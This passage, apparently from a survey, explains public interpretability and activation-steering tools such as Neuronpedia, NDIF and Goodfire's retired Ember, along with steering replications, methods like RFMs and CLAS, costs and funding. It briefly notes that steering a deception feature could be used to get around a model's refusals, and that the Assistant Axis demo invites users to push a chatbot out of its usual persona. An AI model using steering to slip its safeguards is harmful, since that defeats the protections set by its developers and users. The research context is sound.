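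Next, the user opens the feature's page and reads the texts on which it fires most strongly. The page also lists the next tokens that the feature makes more likely and how often the feature fires. The texts come from a limited sample. For one feature of Pythia-70M, a small research model, Neuronpedia drew them from 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would have about a two-in-three chance of never firing in a sample of that size. GPT-4o mini described the Pythia feature as 'mentions of "people" in various contexts'. That description had no score, so a user who relied on it would be trusting the model's judgment.

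Users can check a label by typing their own sentences into a box on the feature's page, which shows how strongly the feature fires on each one. The most useful sentences are those that almost fit the label. If the label mentions blog posts, a user might try a newspaper column, a private letter, and a sentence about a fence post. If the feature fires on all of them, it needs a different label.

Neuronpedia also lets users steer models, as its documentation page *Steering* explains. The user picks a model, adds one or more features, sets the strength of each with a slider, and sends a message. The unmodified model's answer appears on the left and the steered model's on the right.

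By default, the site uses the formula h' = h + αd, where α is the strength. It also offers two other methods. To compare them, suppose the activation h is (3, 4), the steering vector d is (1, 0), and the strength α is 2.

- Simple addition gives (5, 4).
- Orthogonal decomposition multiplies the part of the activation that lies along the vector by the strength, and gives (6, 4). A strength of 0 would delete that part and leave (0, 4).
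- A projection cap stops the activation from going further along the vector than the strength allows, and gives (2, 4). It would leave an activation of (1, 4) alone.

A cap is therefore the gentlest of the three, because it does nothing until the activation passes the limit.

The last step is to compare the steered and unsteered answers. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the two answers can differ even if the steering did nothing. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always choose the most likely token, and a fixed random seed makes a result repeatable. Even then, a single pair of answers is weak evidence, however striking. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, and each returns both answers, so a user with a short script could run a small experiment in an hour, trying 24 prompts at ten strengths each.

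Trying several strengths is usually worthwhile, because the effect of a given strength depends on how large the activations are at that layer. The documentation's example asks Gemma 2 2B to continue a sentence about the most iconic structure on Earth. It sets one feature to a strength of 38.5 and applies a multiplier of 4, which scales the feature's vector by 154.

None of this requires an SAE. A signed-in user can upload any vector of the right length, such as a difference-of-means vector computed elsewhere, and steer with it in the same window. The vector also gets its own page, as a feature does.

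### The other tools, and the gap between browsing and running

Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists the tools available in late 2026. Most began as research code at a laboratory, and Neuronpedia built the public versions.

| Tool | What it does | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Shows what a feature fires on and lets users test it | Dictionaries for most of the 40 listed models |
| MLP neurons | Does the same for single neurons, with explanations from the community | 8.6 million neurons in 10 models |
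| Steering | Changes answers with features or uploaded vectors | Models that the site runs live |
| Circuit tracing | Draws a graph of the features that led to the model's next token | Several small and medium models |
| Attention heads | Shows which earlier tokens a head draws on | Over 36,000 heads in 37 models |
| Natural language autoencoders | Turn an activation into a description in English | Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, as of May 2026 |
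| Jacobian Lens | Lists concepts present in the model's activations at each token | Includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Assistant Axis | Tracks how far a chatbot drifts from its usual persona, and can limit the drift | Llama 3.3 70B |

Circuit tracing goes beyond looking up single features. The user enters a prompt, and the site graphs which transcoder features fed into which others on the way to the answer. This graph is a hypothesis about how the model got its answer, and the site can test it by steering a feature in the graph and checking whether the later steps change as predicted.

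The difficulty with attention heads is finding the right one. Even Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, has 192 of them, 8 in each of its 24 layers. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) look for an induction head, which helps a model repeat a sequence it has already seen. The site has precomputed a score for this behaviour for every head, so the user only has to sort by it. The top result works as an induction head should. When a species name recurs in a text, the head attends to the token that followed the name last time.

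A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that the method helped its researchers find training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English questions in other languages. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but Lin and Chanin (2026), in a post also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn that these models confabulate, and ask outsiders to help develop reliable tests. Neuronpedia limits each user to 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens.

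The two developers also tried feeding SAE features into the description writer. This sometimes produced reasonable labels, for less than a frontier model would cost. They don't know why it works, and recommend taking the result "with a massive block of salt".

The Assistant Axis page, designed by Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Assistant Axis*, lets visitors chat with two copies of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. One copy is the ordinary model. The other has a projection cap that keeps its activations in the region typical of a helpful assistant, and visitors can try to write messages that move them out of that region.

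Neuronpedia listed 40 models in October 2026, but in June it was running only a little over 20 of them live. For the rest, users can read the stored examples but can't test new text or steer. In one snapshot from 2026, Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, had published the features of Qwen3.5-27B without enabling the model itself, and offered a button to request it.

Coverage within a model can also be thin. By June 2026 Neuronpedia had only three of the Qwen Team's 544 dictionaries, each for one middle layer of a different model. Anyone who wants to study the other layers has to download the dictionaries and have a machine to run them on.

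Capacity may become less of a problem. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes new software that now runs all of the site's tools. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large recent model, Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for open-weight models. These are the developer's own benchmarks, and his side-by-side demonstration showed a gain of about sevenfold. Either gain would let the same GPUs serve many more people. Lin says the site can now raise its limits and host larger models.

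### Sending code to a shared model

Neuronpedia's menus cover the common experiments. For anything else, a researcher can write code and send it to NDIF. Northeastern University developed the service with the team that runs Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

Users write their experiments with nnsight, a free Python library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains how it avoids the need for a local GPU. Suppose a researcher wants to add a vector at layer 12 of a 70-billion-parameter model. She writes a few lines that name the layer, add the vector to its output and ask for the result. nnsight records these operations in a structure the paper calls an intervention graph, whereas ordinary Python would run each line immediately and need the model in her computer's memory. The library then sends the graph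 to NDIF, where a server that already has the model loaded runs the model, applies her operations at the right points and returns the values she asked for.

Many people can share one loaded copy of a model this way, even while each of them changes its activations, because their changes don't affect the stored weights. The library also gives access to activations and gradients, so a researcher who knows some Python could compute a difference-of-means vector and steer with it from a laptop, without downloading the model.

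NDIF's *NNsight* offers a free key to anyone who registers, and lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models. These are from 2024 and early 2025, whereas Neuronpedia has models from 2026. A model's age may not matter much for a study of how steering works in general, but it matters more for claims about what current models do.

The two services have overlapped. In January 2026, Neuronpedia was using nnsight to run several of its own models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Since August it has relied on interp-engine.

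### The service that closed

Goodfire's first public tool, released in September 2024, was a chat window for Llama-3-8B with an SAE attached to layer 19. For each token in the model's answer, it estimated how much each feature had raised that token's score above the average score of all possible tokens. It then added up each feature's contributions across the text and listed the features with the largest totals. A user who got a strange answer could see which features had probably caused it and turn them down, without having to search for them by guessing their labels.

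As many people quickly tried out features, Goodfire noticed that some steered the model easily, while others that looked almost the same did little or nothing. The company suspected that the weak ones are spread over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of them. One feature was usually enough to promote a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often took several because the dictionary contained near-duplicates. These are impressions without counts, but they suggest that a newcomer whose first feature fails should try similar ones before giving up.

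In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an API that offered the same kind of control over Llama 3.3 70B, and named the Japanese company Rakuten and the safety organisation Apollo Research among its early users. On both services, Goodfire removed features it associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour, and filtered users' prompts and the model's answers. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. Only someone who controls the server can enforce such rules, and Goodfire's rules ended when the service did.

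The dictionary remained available after Ember closed. Goodfire had released the files a little over a year before the API shut down (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, 2025). Neuronpedia added the 70B dictionary and a live copy of the model in November 2025, and enabled steering later that month (*Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*). Neuronpedia also wrote its own feature labels, which mattered because Goodfire's download page, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, refers users to Ember for the labels.

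| Service | Models | What the user needs | Known limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Over 20 live, up to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | A browser, or a free key for programs | 240 steering requests and 120 activation descriptions an hour | Running, with new tools in October 2026 |
| NDIF | Llama 3.1 in several sizes, DeepSeek-R1 models | Python and a free key | Only the models loaded at the time | Open to the public, server code updated in May 2026 |
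| Goodfire | Llama 3 8B, later Llama 3.3 70B | A browser, later a key | Moderated features, filtered text | Retired in February 2026 |

### Who uses the open tools

Public counts on GitHub, where programmers share code, give a rough idea of a project's reach. Users can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. Ecosyste.ms listed 794 stars and 98 forks for Neuronpedia's code in April 2026. SourcePulse's *neuronpedia* lists 1,179 stars, perhaps because it counted later. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* lists 951 stars and 91 forks for nnsight, but only 45 stars for the NDIF server. The server's low count makes sense, since thousands of people can use a server without looking at its code.

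GitHub stars are a poor measure of use for the same reason. Steering a model in the browser every day leaves no record on GitHub, and someone who starred the project in 2024 may never have opened it. Traffic figures would be better, but they would count requests, a growing share of which probably comes from programs. Lin expects people to use interp-engine through AI agents and recommends adding its name to the agent's instructions.

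The list of releases that Neuronpedia hosts is more informative, because it names the source of each one. In October 2026 there were 35. Ten carry the name of Anthropic or its fellowship programme, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Alibaba. The other 25 come from universities such as Fudan and Stanford, smaller organisations such as EleutherAI, Goodfire and Apollo Research, and individuals. David Chanin, who also maintains SAELens, trained the dictionaries for five of those 25, so there are fewer separate contributors than the number suggests. The four laboratories also account for seven of the nine releases that the site features most prominently.

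Some users are clearly new to the field. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduces several. Michael Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning, took a method that biologists use to find recurring patterns in networks and applied it to Neuronpedia's circuit graphs. Zach Goldfine was still taking an online course when he built a tool that can run on a MacBook and helps replicate interpretability papers. Melissa Wessel made a website that shows two Neuronpedia features side by side. In a later post, Lin and Chanin mention Caleb DeLeeuw, who trained early versions of a natural language autoencoder for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer GPU with 4 GB of memory.

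These examples show that people outside the laboratories can build things with the open tools. Neuronpedia chose which projects to feature, so we can't tell from them how many people try and give up. Being featured in a newsletter isn't peer review, and the creators of several projects call them drafts or beta versions. The newsletter's editors write that starting a project now often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt for an AI model, but when they invited contributions in May, they asked people not to paste the task into a coding agent and submit whatever it produced.

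Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the machine-learning literature and found a growing gap in the study of the largest models' internals. *NDIF*, a conference abstract that offers the service to neuroscientists, attributes this gap to computing costs, which keep most studies on small models. The NDIF service is meant to close the gap, but it is hard to tell from its own records whether it has. They show that a large model is available, but not how many published results came out of it.

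These records don't show what anonymous users want. A person who amplifies a feature for deception may be a safety researcher, a student or somebody trying to get around a model's refusals, and the request looks the same in each case.

### Who pays

Neuronpedia relies mainly on donors who worry about risks from advanced AI. Its home page lists Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, two grant-makers active in that area, along with AISTOF (a fund for AI safety projects), the funding platform Manifund, and Anthropic. In a 2025 history, Lin also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Modal, a cloud company, donated the computing for two of the newer dictionaries. Small donations seem to play little part, as Decode Research's donation page lists only one donor, Chanin.

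A rough calculation shows why Neuronpedia needs large donors. At $3 an hour each, the two GPUs needed to run Llama 3.3 70B would cost about $52,000 a year. Neuronpedia may well pay less, by compressing the model or negotiating a better price, but that estimate covers only one of its more than 20 models and excludes salaries.

Some early projects had little money. Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at DeepMind, was paying for his own work when he posted *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders* on Manifund. He asked for $10,000 for computing to compare training methods and publish good SAEs, first for GPT-2 small and then for models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. He raised $4,025, of which Neel Nanda gave $4,000 and one other person gave $25.

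Nanda wrote that he donated because new training methods were appearing quickly, with "wildly varying amounts of rigour behind them", and few people were checking them or trying them in combination. He didn't fund the full amount because Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped to release its own SAEs, which might make the work redundant. He also disclosed that Joseph Bloom, McGrath's collaborator, was his former student, and that he and McGrath had overlapped at DeepMind. A single donor with ties to both the applicants and their largest competitor therefore decided almost the whole outcome. That may be hard to avoid in such a small field, and he deserves credit for disclosing the ties.

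McGrath later led the research behind Goodfire's Llama 3 preview. Investors provided far more money than the public had, and Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025. Less than a year later, it retired its public tools. The company gave no reason in its notice, but a business has to use its GPUs where it expects a return, and free access for hobbyists rarely brings one.

NDIF has a steadier kind of backer. According to NDIF, it is a research computing project of the National Science Foundation, the US government's agency for basic science, and is meant for researchers and students. Public grants also end, though, and projects like this have to compete for new ones.

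Engineering time is a bottleneck as well as money. Neuronpedia's code is in Lin's personal GitHub account, and he wrote in 2025 that a shortage of engineering time was holding up collaborations. Chanin and colleagues name the few people who do much of the less visible work: Chanin himself for SAEs, Michael Hanna for circuit tracing, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Clément Dumas for nnsight and a companion library. The Neuronpedia website and the SAELens library, two of the main ways into the field, come from the same small organisation.

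If Neuronpedia closed, less would be lost than when Ember closed. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, and the site publishes much of its data for download. According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, the team can usually prepare a missing dataset within 48 hours. Someone else could cheaply put the stored feature pages back online, but live testing and steering would need a new sponsor for the GPUs.

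The services also depend on companies publishing their models and on someone making dictionaries for them. The Google DeepMind team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". Google paid for dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3. For Gemma 4, the next generation, the dictionaries on Neuronpedia in June 2026 came from Chanin and Decode and covered one layer in each of three models.

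## Replications: steering open models on a small budget

Anthropic switched off Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model steered to fixate on the bridge, after 24 hours. People have since reproduced the effect in open-weight models, and researchers with a single GPU have extended it to hundreds of other concepts. It is fairly easy to make a model mention the chosen subject, but making it do so reliably in answers that still make sense takes much more tuning.

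### The Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge

The best-documented copy of the demo came a year and a half later, in *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025). Louapre tried to give Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of Meta's open-weight chatbots, a similar obsession with the Eiffel Tower. As far as he knew, nobody had publicly reproduced the original. He trained nothing himself. He took the SAEs from an earlier public study, found his feature by searching Neuronpedia, and steered the model with about a dozen lines of code using nnsight. He doesn't state his hardware, but at two bytes per parameter the model takes up 16 GB, so a gaming card with 24 GB can hold it.

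The search found Eiffel Tower features in every layer that had a published SAE. Louapre picked one from layer 15 of 32, because features in the middle of a model tend to represent more abstract concepts. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77. Templeton and colleagues had clamped their bridge feature to ten times its maximum, which would be a strength of about 48 for Louapre's feature. However, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

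Even within the usable range, no single strength suited every prompt. When Louapre asked the model who it was, a strength of 8 made it describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 made it repeat nonsense. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made it clearly mention the tower.

He then searched systematically for the best steering strength. In this model, the typical length of an activation roughly equals the layer's number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. The best results came when the added vector was about half that long. Weaker steering had no visible effect, and stronger steering soon reduced the answers to strings of the letter E.

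To measure quality, Louapre used 400 general instructions and had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it brought in the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. With simple addition at the best strength, the averages were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78. He combined each answer's three grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero and at least 1 otherwise. These combined scores averaged 0.44, so at least 56% of the steered answers must have received a zero on at least one of the three criteria. An unsteered copy of the model, prompted to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response, scored 1.67.

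Clamping the feature made more answers mention the Eiffel Tower without making them less fluent. Louapre suspects that simple addition activates other features that counteract the intervention, since the model sometimes claimed to be the tower and then took it back. A lower temperature and a mild penalty for repeated words made the text more fluent. But steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, was only marginally better than steering one. One question he left open is why about 20% of prompts still failed on at least one point, presumably with the improved set-up.

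Steering Llama, a much smaller public model, with a feature from a dictionary someone else trained gives the same kind of result as Golden Gate Claude. We still don't know why Claude stayed coherent under steering that would have made Llama incoherent. Louapre wonders whether Anthropic's model was larger or its feature better chosen, but only Anthropic could test that. Because the replication used only one landmark, we also don't know how many other concepts would have worked.

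Other people have published the parts needed for similar experiments. *Open Concept Steering*, a free library inspired by the Golden Gate demo, includes trained SAEs and features its developer has already identified. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Llama 3.2* describes a side project in which one person built the whole process for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from capturing activations to checking the features, and released the code, data and trained SAEs. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an independent test of feature steering on Llama, reports that the method is promising but that keeping the text coherent was difficult, as it was for Louapre.

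### Qwen's two cases

The Qwen Team's two demonstrations, the stray Chinese in an English answer and the switch to classical Chinese, extend the evidence to another family of models. The classical Chinese case also shows control over style, because the story continued in the same direction while its language changed.

*Qwen-Scope* presents the first case as both a diagnosis and a repair. A Chinese-language feature ranked high on the faulty answer, so the team concluded that the model had moved into an internal direction for generating Chinese. The ranking alone is weak evidence for this, because Chinese text in an answer will activate a Chinese feature whatever caused the model to switch languages. Suppressing the feature did remove the Chinese, which is better evidence.

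The team calls the two cases representative but doesn't report a success rate for either. It also doesn't report how suppressing the feature would affect an answer that should contain some Chinese.

For regular use, the team built the features into training. To reduce language mixing, they penalized language-specific features while fine-tuning the model. Endless repetition was harder to train against because models rarely get stuck in a loop during training, which leaves few bad examples to learn from. By steering the model with features for repetition turned up, the team could produce such examples on demand and use them to train the model against looping.

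### Learning a direction from labelled prompts

Steering with an SAE depends on which features its dictionary contains. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) instead choose a concept first and learn a direction for it from labelled prompts.

One of their examples separates Isaac Newton from Cam Newton, an American football player. The team took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and added a question before each one, asking whether the fact was about Isaac Newton. They labeled sentences from the physicist's article 1 and the others 0. They ran Llama on these prompts and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. For each layer, they trained a small predictor, called a recursive feature machine (RFM), to guess the label from the activation.

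An RFM judges a new activation by its similarity to the labelled ones. For two activations x and z, the similarity is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / b)

Here b sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. At the start, all directions count equally. The predicted label for z is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training activations:

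f(z) = w₁K(z, x₁) + … + wₙK(z, xₙ)

Solving one set of linear equations gives the weights w. The method then works out which directions mattered. At each training activation, it computes the gradient ∇f, which points in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, and the average of these matrices becomes the new M:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

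Suppose that activations have only two entries and that there are two training prompts, with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their matrices are

(4, 2; 2, 1) and (4, −2; −2, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The average is (4, 0; 0, 1). In the next round, a squared difference in the first entry therefore counts four times as much as one in the second. The RFM fits new weights with these distances, computes new gradients, and updates M again. Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight such rounds at each layer. The steering direction is the leading eigenvector of the final M, meaning the direction in which M stretches a vector most. In the example, that is (1, 0).

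Averaging the gradients themselves would be simpler, but it can miss a direction that matters because opposite gradients cancel. If the two gradients were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), their average would be zero, even though the prediction depends on the first entry. Their matrices are both (4, 0; 0, 0), so M keeps that direction. M can't show which way along the direction the concept lies, so the team chose the sign that made activations with the concept score higher.

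To steer, they add each layer's vector to that layer's activations at every token, using the same strength throughout. Louapre's best single-feature set-up changed only one layer.

This takes little compute because the language model only has to process the prompts. The gradients come from the small predictor, so there is no need to train the language model or differentiate through it. With 64 labelled prompts, the smallest number the team used, the linear equations have 64 unknowns. The team tried up to 30 combinations of settings for each predictor, which is practical when each one is this small.

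The experiments on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters ran on one data-centre GPU, an A40 or A100, with 38 to 42 GB of memory. Those on Llama 3.3 70B used two or three nodes of GH200s, a newer Nvidia chip, with about 100 GB each. A university can afford the larger setup, but it is much more than one rented GPU.

### What these directions changed

With the Cam Newton vectors added, Llama described a football career when asked what Newton is known for. With the Isaac Newton vectors added, it described Cam Newton as a seventeenth-century mathematician who wrote the *Principia* when asked about his accomplishments. Two simpler ways of finding the direction did worse. With one, Llama said Newton was a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers, and with the other, it said he invented baseball. These answers were selected, and the team tuned the strength and the choice of layers for each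 method, so the examples illustrate a difference but don't measure it.

The test on computer code is more informative. Beaglehole and colleagues learned a direction from programs partly translated from Python into JavaScript. They then asked the model only to rewrite a Python program, and steered it towards JavaScript. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 5. Because a language model can give broken code a good grade, they also ran 15 programs chosen at random from those with full marks. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the fifteenth did too after they removed a stray curly brace. This supports GPT-4o's top marks but doesn't show how often the steered programs received them.

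On this task, the RFM did best. Principal component analysis, a common way of finding the main direction in a set of differences, produced no valid translations. For translation between human languages, all the methods worked about equally well, including a plain difference of means. A newcomer could reasonably start with the difference of means, which takes a few lines of code, and move to an RFM if it fails.

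The labels can also be numbers on a scale. The team trained RFMs on Amazon reviews of household appliances, using each customer's rating from 1 to 5 as the label. They had Llama and Gemma write reviews of 100 ordinary items while steering them along the learned direction. Changing the steering strength produced moderately good and bad reviews as well as extreme ones. Llama panned a Harry Potter film when steered negatively and praised a student's poor homework when steered positively.

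A direction that separates English from Chinese needn't be one that translates between them, since the characters alone are enough to tell the languages apart. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that, in principle, the directions for detecting a concept and for steering towards it could be completely different. They call the link between the two a fundamental open question. Steering with a detection direction often works, but we don't yet know why, which makes it hard to predict where it will fail.

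### From a few examples to 512 concepts

A later version of the work, published in *Science* in February 2026, included a much broader test. The team tested 512 concepts in five classes on models including Llama and DeepSeek, and found that the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding the patterns for a concept and steering with them took less than one minute on a single A100, with fewer than 500 training samples. Even at $3 an hour for the GPU, each concept would cost less than 5 cents, and all 512 would take under nine hours and cost less than $26.

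Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways "that prompting cannot give you answers to". But in Louapre's experiment, a few sentences of instruction easily beat steering. The two results may be compatible. Steering had little to add in Louapre's experiment because a model will readily mention a landmark when asked, whereas some behaviour is hard to describe or hard to get a model to produce on request.

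In a follow-up study, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) ran the earlier set-up on Llama 3.1 8B and could steer 49.3% of the 512 concepts. They raised this to about 95% by changing how they extracted the vectors and where they applied them.

The follow-up shows how much can hang on a detail that sounds trivial. For each concept, the team took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and asked the model what it thought of them. In half of the prompts, a prefix told the model to play a role, for example someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which tell the model that it is the assistant's turn to speak. The model computes a separate activation for each of those tokens, and a researcher has to choose which one to learn from.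 Davarmanesh and colleagues kept everything else fixed and compared the choices:

| Share of concepts steered, by token | Fears | Lovers of a particular place | Personas | Academic experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
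| New line | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The earlier work used the marker that closes the header. With that marker, steering works for almost every mood but seems impossible for about nine in ten fears. With the opening marker, only two tokens earlier, it works for three-quarters of the fears.

Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² combinations, too many to test. Instead, the team took the token at each layer that attends most to the prefix, on the theory that it carries most of the concept. That raised the average to 78.2%.

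Two more changes brought it to about 95%. The team replaced the labels 0 and 1 with a measure of how strongly the token attended to the prefix, since the prefix doesn't affect every prompt equally. They also steered only the layers where that attention was clearly higher than chance.

A failed attempt at steering is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept, and a beginner who gets nothing from one vector should try another token before giving up. The 95% is a share of concepts, and a concept can count as steered even if some of the answers are bad. The team also developed its method and reported its main result on the same set of 512 concepts, so a fresh set would be a better test. But it did see large gains on other model families and on models with up to 70 billion parameters, which suggests the method isn't fitted to one small Llama.

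Concept vectors also overlap, so hundreds of them provide far fewer separate controls. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed 1,036 of them for Qwen3-8B and found that, by one standard measure, they cover about ten independent directions. For a typical concept, around two-thirds of the vector's squared length lay in six shared directions. The average of all 1,036 vectors partly lines up with a direction that separates positive product reviews from negative ones. Steering towards one concept may therefore also change the tone of the text or bring in a related, unintended concept.

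### Letting the strength vary

One of Louapre's two prompts needed a stronger push than the other could take, and this is a general problem. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, describe the usual remedy as slow. A researcher tries a list of strengths, has the model write answers at each one, and gets a person or another model to grade them. The best strength may still be wrong for the next prompt, and it doesn't carry over to another model. Beaglehole and colleagues searched strengths between 0.2 and 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B when translating text and code, and between 4 and 9 for Gemma 2 9B.

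The solution proposed by Hsu and colleagues, called CLAS, computes the strength afresh for every token and layer. It keeps the steering vector d and adds a second vector c, which reads the activation h:

h' = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

The notation [h, 1] means the activation with an extra 1 at the end. For example, let c be (0.5, 0, −0.5). If the activation is (2, 1), the strength is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the activation is (1, 1), the strength is zero and the model runs unchanged. The team freezes the language model and trains c on ten prompts with good answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, that means training about 131,000 numbers.

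On 11 tasks and four models, a variable strength beat a fixed one in nearly every case. It can also steer parts of the same output in different directions, which a fixed strength can't do. In one demonstration, the model filled in a form with three fields. CLAS made the sentiment of one field more positive and that of another more negative, and left the text of the third unchanged.

CLAS needs more preparation than a plain vector, because a person or another model has to write the ten sample answers. Finding d also took 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task.

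On several tasks, Hsu and colleagues could steer with a random direction, or with one neuron per layer, as long as they had trained the strength. These generally worked less well than directions learned from labelled prompts. But since a random direction can sometimes work, a successful steering experiment doesn't by itself prove that the vector is the model's own representation of the concept.

### Choosing software

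All three of the main experiments above used free code. The tools differ mostly in how much work they leave to the user.

| Tool | What the user supplies | Models in the published tests | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural_controllers, from Beaglehole and colleagues | Labelled prompts (as few as 64) and a strength | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B | Under a minute per concept on an A100, according to UC San Diego |
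| CLAS, from Hsu and colleagues | 50 to 200 labelled prompts and ten sample answers | Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B | Much faster to tune than a search over fixed strengths |
| nnsight, as Louapre used it | A finished vector, a layer and a strength | Llama 3.1 8B | No time given |

nnsight is the natural choice for someone who already has an SAE feature, and it can also send the job to NDIF's shared models. If the user has only a concept, neural_controllers automates more of the steps. Other open-source steering libraries include repeng, EasySteer and pyvene.

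Steering hardly slows a model down. Adding a vector at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 131,000 additions per token, compared with roughly 16 billion operations to run the model. Large differences in speed between tools are more likely to come from how efficiently they run the model, which is where Neuronpedia says its interp-engine gains speed. Someone trying one vector on 50 prompts won't notice much difference. Speed matters more when searching for the right steering strength, which can require generating thousands of answers.

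### One direction or a whole dictionary

A steering vector is cheap because a person has already done the hard part by deciding what to look for. Suppose that the two sets of prompts differ only in the concept, and that an entry of the activation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of σ. With n prompts in each set, the error in the difference of the two averages is about

σ × √(2/n)

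With 32 prompts in each set, the standard error of the difference in means is a quarter of σ, and with 200 it is a tenth. If the concept shifts the entry by as much as σ, a few dozen prompts are enough to detect the shift.

An SAE is trained on unlabeled text, where each concept appears only by chance. Kroonen AI trained an SAE for Qwen 3.5 9B on 50 million tokens. A concept that turns up once in 10 million tokens would appear there about five times, and the SAE has to learn many other concepts from the same text. A steering vector for that concept can be made from prompts written for the purpose, half of which contain it. Five hundred prompts of 50 tokens come to 25,000 tokens, 2,000 times less text than the SAE used.

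The difference in price is smaller. Kroonen AI's four hours on a gaming card would cost about $2 at 50 cents an hour, enough for at least 40 vectors at 5 cents each. Describing the dictionary's 16,384 features at EleutherAI's old rate would add about $15, bringing the total to around a tenth of a cent per feature, far less than the price of a vector. But whoever trains the dictionary can't choose its features, many of them will be useless for the purpose, and it covers only one layer, while 5 cents pays for a vector for every layer.

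The 5 cents also excludes the work of writing the prompts and checking the two sets for accidental differences, such as length. An SAE avoids this problem because nobody has to choose two sets to contrast, but somebody still has to work out what each feature means.

A person with a small budget who already knows which concept to steer should usually start with a vector. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as when a model misbehaves for no visible reason. Once the Qwen Team knew that Chinese was the problem, they could have learned a vector for it from labelled examples. With a subtler fault, the researcher may not know what to put in the two sets of prompts, but a ranked list of active features at least provides some candidates to test.

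## Benchmark comparisons: how well the cheap methods work

A steering vector can cost five cents and looking up a feature is free, but to know which method to try first, a newcomer needs a comparison that runs them on the same model with the same concepts and grades them the same way. In the best-known comparison of this kind, a written prompt steered best, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features steered worse than a simple difference of means. Other researchers have since closed part of the gap, mainly by choosing better features.

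### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of steering Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chatbots at two layers of each model. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so every concept came with an SAE feature that should have matched it.

Most of the other methods learn from examples. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model itself served as the contrast. At less than $0.00006 per response, the examples for one concept cost under a cent.

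In the detection test, each method scored new texts, and the team measured how often a text with the concept scored higher than one without it. Some texts were traps that used a related word in a different sense. If the concept were river banks, for example, a trap would be a text about banks that lend money.

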